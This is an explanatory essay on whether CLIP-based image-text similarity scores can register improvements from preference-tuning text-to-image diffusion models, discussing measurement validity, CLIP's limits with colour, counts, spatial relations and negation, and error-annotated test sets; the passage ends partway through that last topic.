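# Can image-text similarity scores detect gains from preference tuning?

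## Background: similarity scores, preference tuning and instruments that measure change

An image-text similarity score measures how closely a picture matches a piece of text. The most common is CLIPScore, which researchers compute with CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Developers of text-to-image generators, programs that turn a written prompt into a picture, use the score to check whether their pictures match the prompts. Many developers also apply preference tuning to a finished generator, training it further on records of which images people preferred. Papers on preference tuning often report the similarity score before and after, and readers have to decide what a rise, a fall or no change means.

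In one published case, a preference-tuned model ranked well above its untuned version in user votes, but their image-text similarity scores were nearly equal. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, tuned the openly available generator SDXL with a method they call MaPO. They entered the tuned model anonymously in Imgsys, a public benchmark in which users vote on images from competing models. On 3 June 2024 it ranked 7th of 25, and untuned SDXL ranked 18th. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, later ran a CLIP-based score on the MaPO checkpoint (the saved weights of the trained network) that its developers had released. SDXL scored 36.36 and the tuned version 36.44.

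The model rose eleven places in the voting, but its similarity score hardly changed. The pictures may follow their prompts no better than before, and voters may have rewarded something else, such as lighting or composition. Alternatively, the pictures may follow their prompts better, and the score may be too insensitive to detect the improvement. The votes don't show which explanation is right, because Imgsys asked its users to choose the better image overall, combining prompt adherence, semantics and aesthetics in a single question. The case still illustrates the problem, although the votes and the scores are based on different prompts, and neither paper establishes that the Imgsys entry and the released checkpoint are the same model.

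### From a picture and a caption to a number

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two lists have the same length, so that one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. For a text embedding c and an image embedding v,

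cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

where the numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. CLIP computes the cosine of every image with every text in the batch, and the training adjusts both networks so as to raise the cosines of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which sets each batch's true pairs against more than a billion false pairings. If s(i, j) is the cosine of image i with text j, the loss for image i is

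−log [ exp(k · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(k · s(i, j)) ]

with a mirror-image term for each text, and with a multiplier k that the training itself sets, up to a cap of 100.

In this formula, adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, so training depends only on the differences between cosines. A cosine of 0.3 therefore does not mean "a good match" in any absolute sense, and a different CLIP model may give equally good matches a higher or lower cosine. With k at 100, a text whose cosine is 0.31 receives about 2.7 times the probability of one at 0.30. A small gap can thus be substantial inside CLIP, though a person may or may not notice the corresponding difference between two pictures.

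CLIPScore itself comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who defined it as

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

and took the average over all pairs as the score of a whole set. The factor of 2.5 is there for readability. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and the values they did see ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so that multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over something like 0 to 1. (The theoretical ceiling is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes.) The rescaling does not alter which of two pairs scores higher.

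The measure was built to judge captions, which involves comparing candidate captions for a fixed image. Someone evaluating an image generator instead compares images for a fixed prompt. The formula is the same in both cases, but a measure that works well for captions may not work well for generated images.

Embeddings in ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that Hessel and colleagues used, have 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the prompt's embedding be (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and let one picture's embedding be (6, 2, −3), which has length 7. The products are 12, 2 and −6, which sum to 8, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 7), or 0.381, and the CLIPScore is 0.952. A second picture's embedding, (6, −3, −2), also has length 7, but its products sum to 5, so its cosine is only 0.238 and its CLIPScore 0.595.

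Many papers report a "CLIP score" that is not this quantity. Some give the raw cosine. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, report values around 30, which is 100 times the cosine, and the figures from Kang and colleagues are evidently on that scale too. *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (2024) appears to use ten times the cosine, with SDXL at 3.664. The MaPO result under each convention is as follows.

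| Convention | SDXL | SDXL after MaPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.3636 | 0.3644 | 0.0008 |
| CLIPScore (2.5 × cosine) | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.002 |
| 10 × cosine | 3.636 | 3.644 | 0.008 |
| 100 × cosine | 36.36 | 36.44 | 0.08 |

All four rows describe the same rise of about 0.2 per cent. Converting to a common scale is not enough to make papers comparable, because scores also depend on the checkpoint and the prompts. Hessel and colleagues computed their scores with ViT-B/32 and Ross and colleagues with the larger ViT-L/14, and no multiplication converts one set of scores into the other. Kang and colleagues scored untuned SDXL at 36.36 on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts and at 38.86 on the HPDv2 test prompts. That difference of 2.5 points, with no change to the model, is about thirty times the apparent effect of the tuning. The safe comparison is between two models that the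 same people scored with the same checkpoint on the same prompts.

### What preference tuning changes

The generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. Preference tuning further trains a model that can already do this, using a large set of human choices. Each record usually contains a prompt and two images, one that a person chose and one that the same person rejected. The training set of Pick-a-Pic v2 contains about 900,000 such pairs for about 58,000 distinct prompts.

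One way to use the records is to train a reward model, a separate network that gives an image a number r for a given prompt. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties these numbers to choices:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

An image whose reward is 1 higher than another's should be chosen over it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers fit the reward model to the recorded choices and then tune the generator to produce images with high reward. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its original state, because without it the generator can learn to produce images that score well but look bad.

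The other approach doesn't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the generator to make the chosen image more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. The exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to an image is hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO, the diffusion version of the method, instead adds noise to both images and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. The loss falls when the tuned network improves on the frozen copy by more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. MaPO uses the same kind of pairs without the frozen copy. Other recent work, cited in *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several images for one prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward.

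None of these methods has a separate term in its objective for whether the image matches the prompt. The tuning pushes the generator towards whatever distinguished chosen images from rejected ones, which could be the presence of a hat that the prompt mentioned or the warmth of the evening light.

Most published comparisons start from one of two base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) or its successor SDXL. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, report that the main network has 860 million parameters in SD1.5 and 2.6 billion in SDXL. Neither model is recent, but researchers still use them because the weights are public and earlier results are available for comparison. Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve PAINE*, still call SDXL a popular academic benchmark. SD1.5 encodes its prompt with the text network of a CLIP model, ViT-L, and SDXL uses that same network together with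 a larger one of the same type. Scoring either model's images with CLIP ViT-L therefore relies partly on a component that the generator already contains.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers use the word "alignment" for two different properties. In "text-image alignment" it means that the picture shows what the prompt asks for, while in "aligning diffusion models with human preferences" it means that people like the output. Bai and colleagues use the word in both senses. Hong and colleagues measure text-image alignment with PickScore, a model of human choices, and so use the second property as a proxy for the first.

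People can prefer one image to another even when both match the prompt equally well. Ross and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a purple dog lying across a flower bed. Suppose that the base model draws this scene in flat, dull light and the tuned model draws it at sunset. Most people would presumably pick the second image, although it matches the prompt no better than the first. If the base model had instead drawn a brown dog and the tuned model a purple one, people might have preferred the tuned model's image because it matched the prompt better. "Prompt faithfulness" is a less ambiguous name for the extent to which an image shows what its prompt asks for, and "preference gain" for an increase in how often people prefer the tuned model's images, whatever their reason. The user study in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference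 Optimization* (2024) asked separately about general preference, visual appeal and the match with the prompt, whereas a single vote for the better image measures only preference.

The automatic scores divide in a similar way. A similarity score such as CLIPScore comes from the cosine alone, with no training on human ratings. A learned preference score comes from a model trained on human choices or ratings; PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are the best known. The two kinds are built similarly, and Kim and colleagues describe CLIPScore as the progenitor of most preference predictors. For example, *Human Preference Score* (2023) obtained its score by fine-tuning CLIP on human choices between generated images. Despite the resemblance, the fine-tuned model has a different target, which is to predict those choices.

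Other scores measure how faithfully a picture follows its prompt by using a model to answer questions about the picture. For TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions (is there a dog? is the dog purple?), a vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. A picture that fails one of four questions scores 75. DSG also makes some questions depend on others, so a "yes" to the question about the dog's colour earns nothing if the answering model finds no dog. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the picture shows the prompt, and the score is the model's probability of answering "yes".

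Authors report all of these as averages or win rates. Kang and colleagues, for example, generate one image from the tuned model and one from the base model with the same prompt and random seed, and count how often the tuned model's image scores higher. A win rate of 50 per cent means no advantage. Win rates don't show how large the difference is on any one prompt, and a win rate computed from scores is different from one computed from people's choices.

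### What a measuring instrument has to do

When a patient's questionnaire score hardly changes after treatment, psychologists and medical researchers must decide whether the treatment did not work or the questionnaire failed to detect its effect. Their terms for this problem also apply to image-text similarity scores, and a bathroom scale can illustrate them.

Reliability is the degree to which a reading stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Someone who steps on a scale twice in a row should see the same weight. If the two readings differ by a kilogram, the scale cannot show that a week of dieting took off half a kilogram. The equivalent test for a generator is to run the same model on the same prompts with new random seeds.

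Validity is how far an instrument measures what people say it measures. The scale is valid for weight but is a poor measure of body fat. An owner who loses two kilograms of fat and gains two of muscle will see no change, even if the scale works perfectly. This corresponds to the first reading of the MaPO case, in which the score correctly shows no change in faithfulness and the voters were responding to something else. Ross and colleagues examine the validity of CLIPScore and several question-based scores, starting from the modest requirement that a measure of whether text and image match should be sensitive to both the text and the image.

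Responsiveness is how closely changes in an instrument's reading follow real changes in what it measures. Suppose the scale shows weight only in steps of five kilograms. Its readings are consistent and easily distinguish a child from an adult, but its owner can lose two kilograms without the display changing. In the second interpretation of the MaPO case, the similarity score has the same limitation. A score can correlate respectably with human ratings across a mixed collection of good and bad images and still fail to detect the effect of tuning, because the differences within such a collection may be much larger than those tuning produces.

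You can easily test whether a bathroom scale responds to change by standing on it, picking up a five-kilogram sack of potatoes and checking whether the reading rises by five kilograms. The test works because you already know the sack's weight. Preference tuning is harder to use as a test because the votes show only that people like the new pictures better. Prompt faithfulness may not have improved, in which case the score would have no gain to detect.

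## Deciding which improvement the score is supposed to detect

If a similarity score stays flat after preference tuning, it has failed only if the images became more faithful to their prompts. Evaluators therefore need to specify which improvement they expect before they can judge whether the score is sensitive enough. Preference data make this difficult because people choose images for faithfulness, beauty, realism and detail, and most datasets record only which image they chose.

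### What a vote for the better image contains

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) point out in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that dataset builders have asked their raters different questions. Pick-a-Pic users clicked the image they personally preferred. Raters for HPD, the dataset behind HPSv2, ranked images by aesthetic appeal, match with the text and image quality together. Raters for ImageRewardDB, the source of ImageReward, were told to focus on match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Two generators tuned on different datasets among these learn different things, although both count as preference-tuned.

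A narrower question doesn't fully solve the problem. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that every face was AI-generated. Half were real photographs, so the researchers could compare two faces within a set that had no generation errors. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when told to rank by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) and when told to rank by fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018), though the tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028).

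Collecting more votes doesn't separate people's reasons for preferring an image. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between images from competing models. They say such preference data captures aesthetics well but largely misses whether an image includes every requested object, so they added a separate reward for faithfulness. It is cleaner to ask annotators about each reason separately. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) presents 918,315 choices in which annotators judged image pairs on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. In one of its examples, the more attractive picture gets the boats on the river wrong.

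### Four outcomes for one prompt

Take the prompt "two red cubes on a blue table", and suppose that the base model draws one red cube and one orange cube on a blue table, in flat light. Four yes-or-no checks cover the prompt: are there two cubes, are both red, is the table blue, and are the cubes on it? The picture passes three of them. Tuning can then lead to any of these outcomes:

| What improved | The tuned model's picture | Votes for the better image | Checks passed | A good faithfulness score |
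|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One cube still orange, flat light | About even | 3 of 4 | Flat |
| Appearance only | One cube still orange, soft light and fine texture | Favour the tuned model | 3 of 4 | Flat |
| Faithfulness only | Both cubes red, flat light | Favour the tuned model | 4 of 4 | Rises |
| Both | Both cubes red, soft light and fine texture | Favour the tuned model, probably by more | 4 of 4 | Rises as much as for faithfulness only |

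When only appearance improves, a flat score is correct. But the score would also be flat if tuning had corrected a cube's colour and the score had missed it. The MaPO case is ambiguous for this reason. Someone has to check the colour of the cubes, by eye or with another instrument, before concluding that the score is insensitive.

If a score rises more when faithfulness and appearance both improve than when only faithfulness does, it is picking up appearance. Mannering and colleagues ran something close to a test of this. They edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits and scored every result against the caption "a photo of a face". All the edited pictures still fit that caption, so a score that measured only faithfulness should not have changed. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both rose with attractiveness (correlations of 0.64 and 0.68). For CLIP, attractiveness was not among the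 five strongest correlates, but heavy make-up was, at −0.33. CLIP's scores therefore did not track attractiveness here, but they still varied with appearance.

Tuning can also make images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt, in which case a good similarity score should fall while votes rise. Mannering and colleagues found that preference-tuned generation can override a prompt that asks for an unattractive face. Learned preference scores may encourage this. *Position* (2025), which argues that a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression, tested HPSv3, a later relative of HPSv2, on photographs with deliberately unattractive styles. These scored lower than clean images that lacked the style, even though the prompt had asked for it.

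Developers can partly choose which improvement to aim for. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes separate training sets for the two purposes, one built by degrading the content of a prompt and the other by degrading its quality terms. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one reward for faithfulness, another for aesthetics and a third for portraits, with faithfulness treated as the most fundamental. Researchers can tell from recipes like these which gain to expect, but they can't tell from generic votes, and they disagree about what to assume in that case.

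### Is a preference gain a faithfulness gain?

If people mostly prefer images because they follow the prompt, a tuned model that wins more votes should also follow prompts better, and a similarity score that stays flat seems to have missed the improvement. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, concluding that human judgments are "closely tied" to text-image alignment. Their method needs no human votes and trains SD1.5 to associate an image with its true caption rather than a subtly altered one, such as one with "inside" changed to "outside".

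They offer two kinds of evidence. One is a set of four image pairs from a public preference dataset, in each of which the preferred image is also the more faithful. In one pair, for example, the prompt asks for two androids holding hands, and only in the preferred image do they do so. Four chosen pairs prove that faithfulness sometimes decides a vote, but not how often. The other is a regression across models. For each model, Cheng Xian and colleagues computed how much better it predicts the noise in an image when it has the true caption than when it has the altered one, and they plotted this against "human preference metrics". Those metrics are learned scores, though, not people's choices. (The main text calls the correlation positive and the appendix calls it negative, although the explanation in both places fits a positive one.)

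Their win rates suggest a weaker link. Before the caption training, they fine-tuned SD1.5 on high-quality images with ordinary captions. On 400 test prompts, the resulting model beat the original 76 per cent of the time by PickScore but only 52 per cent by CLIP (208 wins to 192). Adding the caption training raised the figures to 83 and 56 per cent. The first step therefore produced about four fifths of the final PickScore advantage over an even split, but almost no advantage by CLIP. It may have improved mainly appearance, or CLIP may have missed a gain in faithfulness. The figures therefore don't refute the view, but they give no reason to assume it.

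Other developers aim at appearance and hope only to preserve faithfulness. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* introduces SPO, which compares slightly different versions of the same partly denoised image, so that the preferred version differs mostly in fine detail and not in layout. Ten people compared 300 pairs of images from SDXL with and without SPO:

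| Question | SPO better | Draw | SDXL better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 76.9% | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| General preference | 63.2% | 13.5% | 23.3% |
| Match with the prompt | 51.3% | 18.3% | 30.4% |

The gain is largest where SPO's developers intended it, but the raters also saw better faithfulness, by a margin of 21 points. An automatic check found much less. GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that uses object detectors to test things like counts, colours and positions, gave SDXL 53.4 and SPO 55.2. Diffusion-DPO, which had no particular aesthetic aim, reached 59.6. Yet when the raters compared SPO with Diffusion-DPO for match with the prompt, they favoured SPO, by 33.7 per cent to 24.4. The prompts were different, which may account for the conflict. It is also possible that prettier pictures looked more faithful to the raters, much as attractive faces looked like better generations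 to the participants in the face study. SPO's developers themselves suggest that the two properties are "probably often blended". Their evidence supports a large gain in appearance and a small one in faithfulness, and a nearly flat similarity score would be a fair reading of that. (Showing that faithfulness did not fall takes a different kind of test.)

A more radical answer is to stop using CLIPScore. In 2023, *Human Preference Score* found that CLIP scores do not fully match human choices, and treated preference as a dimension that existing metrics failed to track. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces CLIPScore with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward, arguing that CLIPScore is an indirect proxy for preference and can miss failures of realism, visual quality and fine composition. The paper does not test this argument directly, but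 another of its experiments supports it. CLIP's labels for pairs from Pick-a-Pic matched the human choices 50 per cent of the time, which is chance level, while labels from a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, matched them 83 per cent of the time.

That is a good reason not to use CLIPScore as a measure of preference, but Pham and colleagues' human study suggests that evaluators still need a measure of faithfulness. They asked raters about visual quality, general preference and prompt following separately. A model tuned on 5,000 human-labelled pairs beat one tuned on a mixture of 1,250 human and 3,750 machine labels in 57.3 per cent of comparisons for visual quality and 58.6 per cent for prompt following, excluding ties. In their main comparison, between two ways of using the mixed labels, the figures were 57.3 and 53.4 per cent. Nearly half the prompt-following judgments in that comparison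 were tied, and the confidence interval included 50 per cent. Faithfulness therefore clearly improved in the first case and perhaps not in the second, a difference that a single preference score would not have shown.

On this evidence, the share of a preference gain that comes from better faithfulness varies with the training data and the method. An evaluator therefore has to determine it for each tuned model and can't safely assume that preference gains are, or are not, faithfulness gains.

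### From an idea to a number

Machine learning papers often choose a metric for a concept without first defining the concept, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*. As a remedy, they borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instrument that puts the definition into practice, and the resulting measurements. People can then debate whether the definition is right without also having to debate the instrument.

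For the cube prompt, the broad concept is "the picture matches the text". An explicit definition might be the share of the four checks that the picture passes. Choosing this definition means giving the colour of the table the same weight as the number of cubes, and ignoring a cat sitting beside them. Ban and colleagues count unrequested additions as faults only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, since a prompt for an Impressionist country road leaves room for a few flowers. The definition also has to account for style words. If a prompt asks for "hyper-detailed" cubes, detail is part of faithfulness as well as appearance.

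The evaluator next chooses an instrument, perhaps a vision-language model that answers the four questions, and then uses it to produce the number, 75 for the base model's picture. An evaluator who starts with CLIPScore has skipped the definition, because a cosine similarity includes no rule for how many points to deduct for an orange cube. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) does this openly. It counts an image as sufficiently aligned if its CLIP score exceeds a threshold, and it uses a separate predictor to rate the image's looks. This is workable as a training reward, but it defines alignment by the CLIP score itself. Automated judges with written instructions can also lack a clear definition. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at three studies that had language models rate the "fluency" of summaries on the same benchmark. One used the benchmark's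 definition with a confusing addition, one wrote its own, and one gave none.

Wallach and colleagues list several ways to question an instrument, and two apply here. Discriminant validity requires that measurements of different concepts differ, so a faithfulness score should not simply follow an aesthetic score. Hypothesis validity requires that measurements support what is already known about the concept, so correcting the orange cube and changing nothing else should raise the score.

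### Writing the forecast down before scoring

Almost any result can be explained once the scores are in. A rise can be read as better faithfulness, no change as a sign that the tuning was about aesthetics, and a fall as a sign that the metric is outdated. The remedy is to commit to a forecast before scoring. Mannering and colleagues' face study is a usable model because it specifies what each hypothesis predicts, including the direction, and which test and threshold will decide the result.

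For a tuned generator, the forecast starts from the training data. If the data are generic votes, the evaluator can look through a sample of the pairs and note whether each chosen image won on content, on looks or on both. The aim then determines which measures should move:

| Measure | Tuning for appearance | Tuning for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, such as CLIPScore | Flat | Small rise |
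| Question-based score, such as TIFA | Flat | Rise |
| Learned preference score, such as PickScore | Rise | Rise, possibly small |
| Votes on match with the prompt | Flat, or a slight rise if looks sway the raters | Rise |
| Votes on visual appeal | Rise | Flat |

The size of the expected rise comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of prompts on which tuning corrects the image and g the average rise in the score per correction. Let q be the share on which it introduces an error and h the average fall per error. Then

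expected change in the mean score = p · g − q · h

Suppose that g and h are both 1 point on the scale of 100 times the cosine. Diffusion-DPO's gain on GenEval is a net six corrections per hundred images, so the expected rise in the score is 0.06. For SPO, the expected rise is 0.02. The rise of 0.08 that Kang and colleagues measured for MaPO would mean a net eight corrections per hundred images, which few people would consider negligible. The value of 1 is illustrative, and an evaluator can replace it with a measured value by scoring pairs of images that differ in a single known error.

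The written forecast should therefore specify the prompts, the CLIP checkpoint, the expected direction and rough size of the change in each measure, and the range of changes that will count as flat. If the predicted rise in the similarity score is smaller than that range, the score cannot detect that improvement on those prompts, which is better to know before generating the images.

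## Testing what a similarity score can register

When tuning corrects an error, the rise in the similarity score depends on the kind of error. If a prompt asks for two red cubes on a table and the generator previously rendered one of them orange, the score will probably rise once both are red. If the generator previously put the cubes under the table, the score may hardly change once they are on top, because CLIP's embeddings carry little information about position. Some of these differences follow from the way CLIP compares a picture with a prompt, while others only show up in tests on pictures whose errors are already known.

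### Why one vector per picture loses information

The captions "a horse eats grass" and "grass eats a horse" contain the same words. An encoder that gave every word a vector and added the vectors up could not distinguish them:

horse + eats + grass = grass + eats + horse

Researchers call a text encoder that ignores word order a bag of words. CLIP's text network processes words in order and could use that information, but its training rarely requires it to. A caption about horses and grass competes with 32,767 others in its batch, nearly all of them about other things, so the objects alone are usually enough to find the match. The batch hardly ever includes a caption with the same words in another order. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, proved that some text encoders reach the optimum of CLIP's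 training objective and still fail to distinguish a caption from a copy with words swapped, replaced or added, so more training of the same kind would not necessarily help. The proof shows only that such encoders exist, and measurement is needed to determine how closely a particular CLIP model resembles one.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, look for the fault in the geometry instead. They assume perfect encoders and ask where each embedding would have to lie, given that all embeddings have length 1. A picture of two objects should lie close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, and the best such point is the sum of the two vectors, scaled back to length 1. A colour moves an object's vector a short distance k towards the vector of that colour. For a red cube and a blue sphere, before scaling, this gives

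(cube + k·red) + (sphere + k·blue) = (cube + k·blue) + (sphere + k·red)

and the right-hand side is the embedding of a blue cube and a red sphere. If the two pictures have the same embedding, every prompt has the same cosine with both. By this argument, a picture of two blue cubes on a red table would score as well on "two red cubes on a blue table" as the correct picture does.

The same arithmetic removes counts, unless the encoder records number separately. Two identical cubes add up to 2·cube and three add up to 3·cube, and scaling to length 1 turns both into cube.

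For negation, Kang, Song and colleagues require "not a cat" to be less similar to "a cat" than any other text is, which makes its vector −cat. The similarity of "not a cat" and "not a dog" is then

(−cat) · (−dog) = cat · dog

which is also the similarity of "a cat" and "a dog". But "not a cat" and "not a dog" are both true of almost every picture, so they ought to be much more alike than that. There is a simpler cause as well. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), captions with negation are so rare in CLIP's training data that "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" end up with nearly the same embedding.

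CLIP's text network accepts 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software cuts off the rest before the embedding is computed. In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) wrote test prompts of up to 180 tokens and pointed out that this puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage. If a prompt first mentions a cat at token 100, an image earns no credit for including it. An evaluator can quickly check for this problem by counting the tokens in the test prompts.

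### Which losses a better encoder can reduce

Kang, Song and colleagues conclude that retraining or fine-tuning CLIP cannot repair these faults as long as the score is a cosine between two single vectors. That conclusion is too strong for the pairing of colours with objects.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested where CLIP loses the pairing of colours with objects. Using computer-drawn scenes of two coloured shapes, they trained linear classifiers to recover a given object's colour from a single embedding. With eight possible colours, and on combinations absent from the training set, the classifiers were right 96 per cent of the time from the picture's embedding and 100 per cent from the caption's. But when CLIP had to choose between a picture's true caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right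 only 58 per cent of the time. Both embeddings contain the pairing but encode it differently, so their cosine similarity does not reliably reflect it. Multiplying the text embeddings by one trained matrix raised the matching accuracy to 95 per cent, with both of CLIP's networks unchanged.

The corrected score can work with one vector for the picture and one for the caption, even though the proof seems to rule this out. The proof relies on idealised assumptions, placing a two-object picture exactly at the sum of its parts. An embedding slightly off that point can still be closest to the right objects, and the deviation can record which colour belongs to which. Kang, Song and colleagues show that random deviations do not help, but a deviation that differs systematically between a red cube and a red sphere would. However, the matrix made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, so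 storing more of one kind of information in a vector does seem to leave less room for others.

CLIP's text embedding loses more information about spatial relations than about colour. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes a test that edits one word of a caption to change the colour or spatial relation, then measures how well the new label can be recovered from the embedding. For colour, the embedding kept 94 per cent of the signal in a simple bag-of-words representation, but for spatial relations it kept only 19 per cent. The relation can still be identified inside the network at the place where the word occurs, but it is largely missing from the final vector. A matrix applied to that vector therefore receives far less information about "under" than about "red".

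These accuracies from Kang, Song and colleagues show that switching to another single-vector model does not reliably fix the problem either. NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned on captions with shuffled words, and SigLIP is a later relative trained with a different loss. The last column shows Kang, Song and colleagues' own alternative, which keeps a vector for every word and every image patch and trains a small network on the resulting grid of cosines.

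| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | NegCLIP | SigLIP | Grid of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of objects (VG attribution) | 50% | 61.3% | 72.4% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25% | 31.9% | 33.2% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| Negation (NegBench, VOC images) | 25% | 38.3% | 26.5% | 29.7% | 49.0% |

NegCLIP gained eleven points on attributes and lost twelve on negation. Only the grid made much difference on spatial relations. Other groups have tried new training signals. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), for example, adds a loss for reconstructing the caption from its embedding, which encourages the encoder to keep the relationships between words.

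A text encoder that accepts longer input removes the 77-token limit, and better training can recover much of the information about which colour belongs to which object. Positions and negation are harder to recover as long as the score compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for the text. These changes don't improve ordinary CLIPScores that have already been computed, and an evaluator who switches models has to rescore the images from both before and after tuning.

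### Does unrequested detail lower the score?

Preference tuning often produces richer pictures, with more texture and busier backgrounds. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP penalises such pictures although people like them better. They write the score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v) the information in the picture and I(v; t) the information they share. Suppose that the prompt holds 10 units. A plain picture with 16 units, 8 of them shared, scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer picture with 25 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√250, or 0.57. The richer picture shows more of what the prompt asked for and still scores lower.

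CLIP does not compute any of these quantities, and Ba and colleagues do not derive the approximation. The geometry of cosines gives a better reason to expect the effect. In the idealised model, a picture of a dog has a cosine of 1 with "a dog". If a tree is added and the dog stays the same, the embedding becomes (dog + tree)/√2, and the cosine falls to 0.71 if the two vectors are at right angles.

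The paper's own evidence is mixed. Ba and colleagues report that images SD3.5-Turbo generated from short prompts had an average CLIP score of 0.340. When a language model first enriched the prompts, the average fell to 0.326, while an automatic aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. The fall is 1.4 points on the scale of 100 times the cosine, about seventeen times the rise in the MaPO case. But an enriched prompt can crowd out or alter something the original prompt asked for, in which case a lower score is correct. The paper's averages don't show whether the drop reflects such losses or a failure of the score to register better images.

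Results from Ba and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that CLIP generally penalises richer images. They compared images from enriched prompts with images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred, and CLIP scored the richer image higher in 52.8 per cent of pairs. A general penalty should have pushed this below 50 per cent. However, the richer images came from state-of-the-art generators, so they may have followed their prompts better, which could have offset a penalty. The comparison also provides little evidence about human taste, because Ba and colleagues labelled the richer image as better by design and did not ask people to choose.

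Ten annotators judged images on how well they expressed the prompt and how appealing they looked. The model tuned with a reward for visual quality won 70.9 per cent of comparisons with the untuned one, and its CLIP score rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.342. Tuning the same generator on PickScore lowered the CLIP score to 0.332 and the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.66. At least part of the drop in CLIP score may therefore reflect real errors rather than the predicted penalty for unrequested detail. Such detail can plausibly lower a similarity score, but an evaluator should check the pictures before attributing a lower score to it.

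### Ranking images by counted errors

To find out which errors a score registers, researchers need images whose errors they have counted. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a collection, T2IScoreScore, with 165 prompts and about 2,800 images. Each prompt has between 4 and 76 images, grouped by their errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one group has a blue shirt, another has no fruit, and a third has both errors. The test compares the third group with each of the other two, but doesn't compare those two with each other, because people could reasonably disagree about which error is worse.

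The images come from three sources. The researchers generated the synthetic images from prompts with deliberate omissions and changes. Others are stock photographs, with a "prompt" written afterwards to fit one of them. The rest contain mistakes that generators made when given ordinary prompts, and are the closest to what an evaluator of a tuned model would see.

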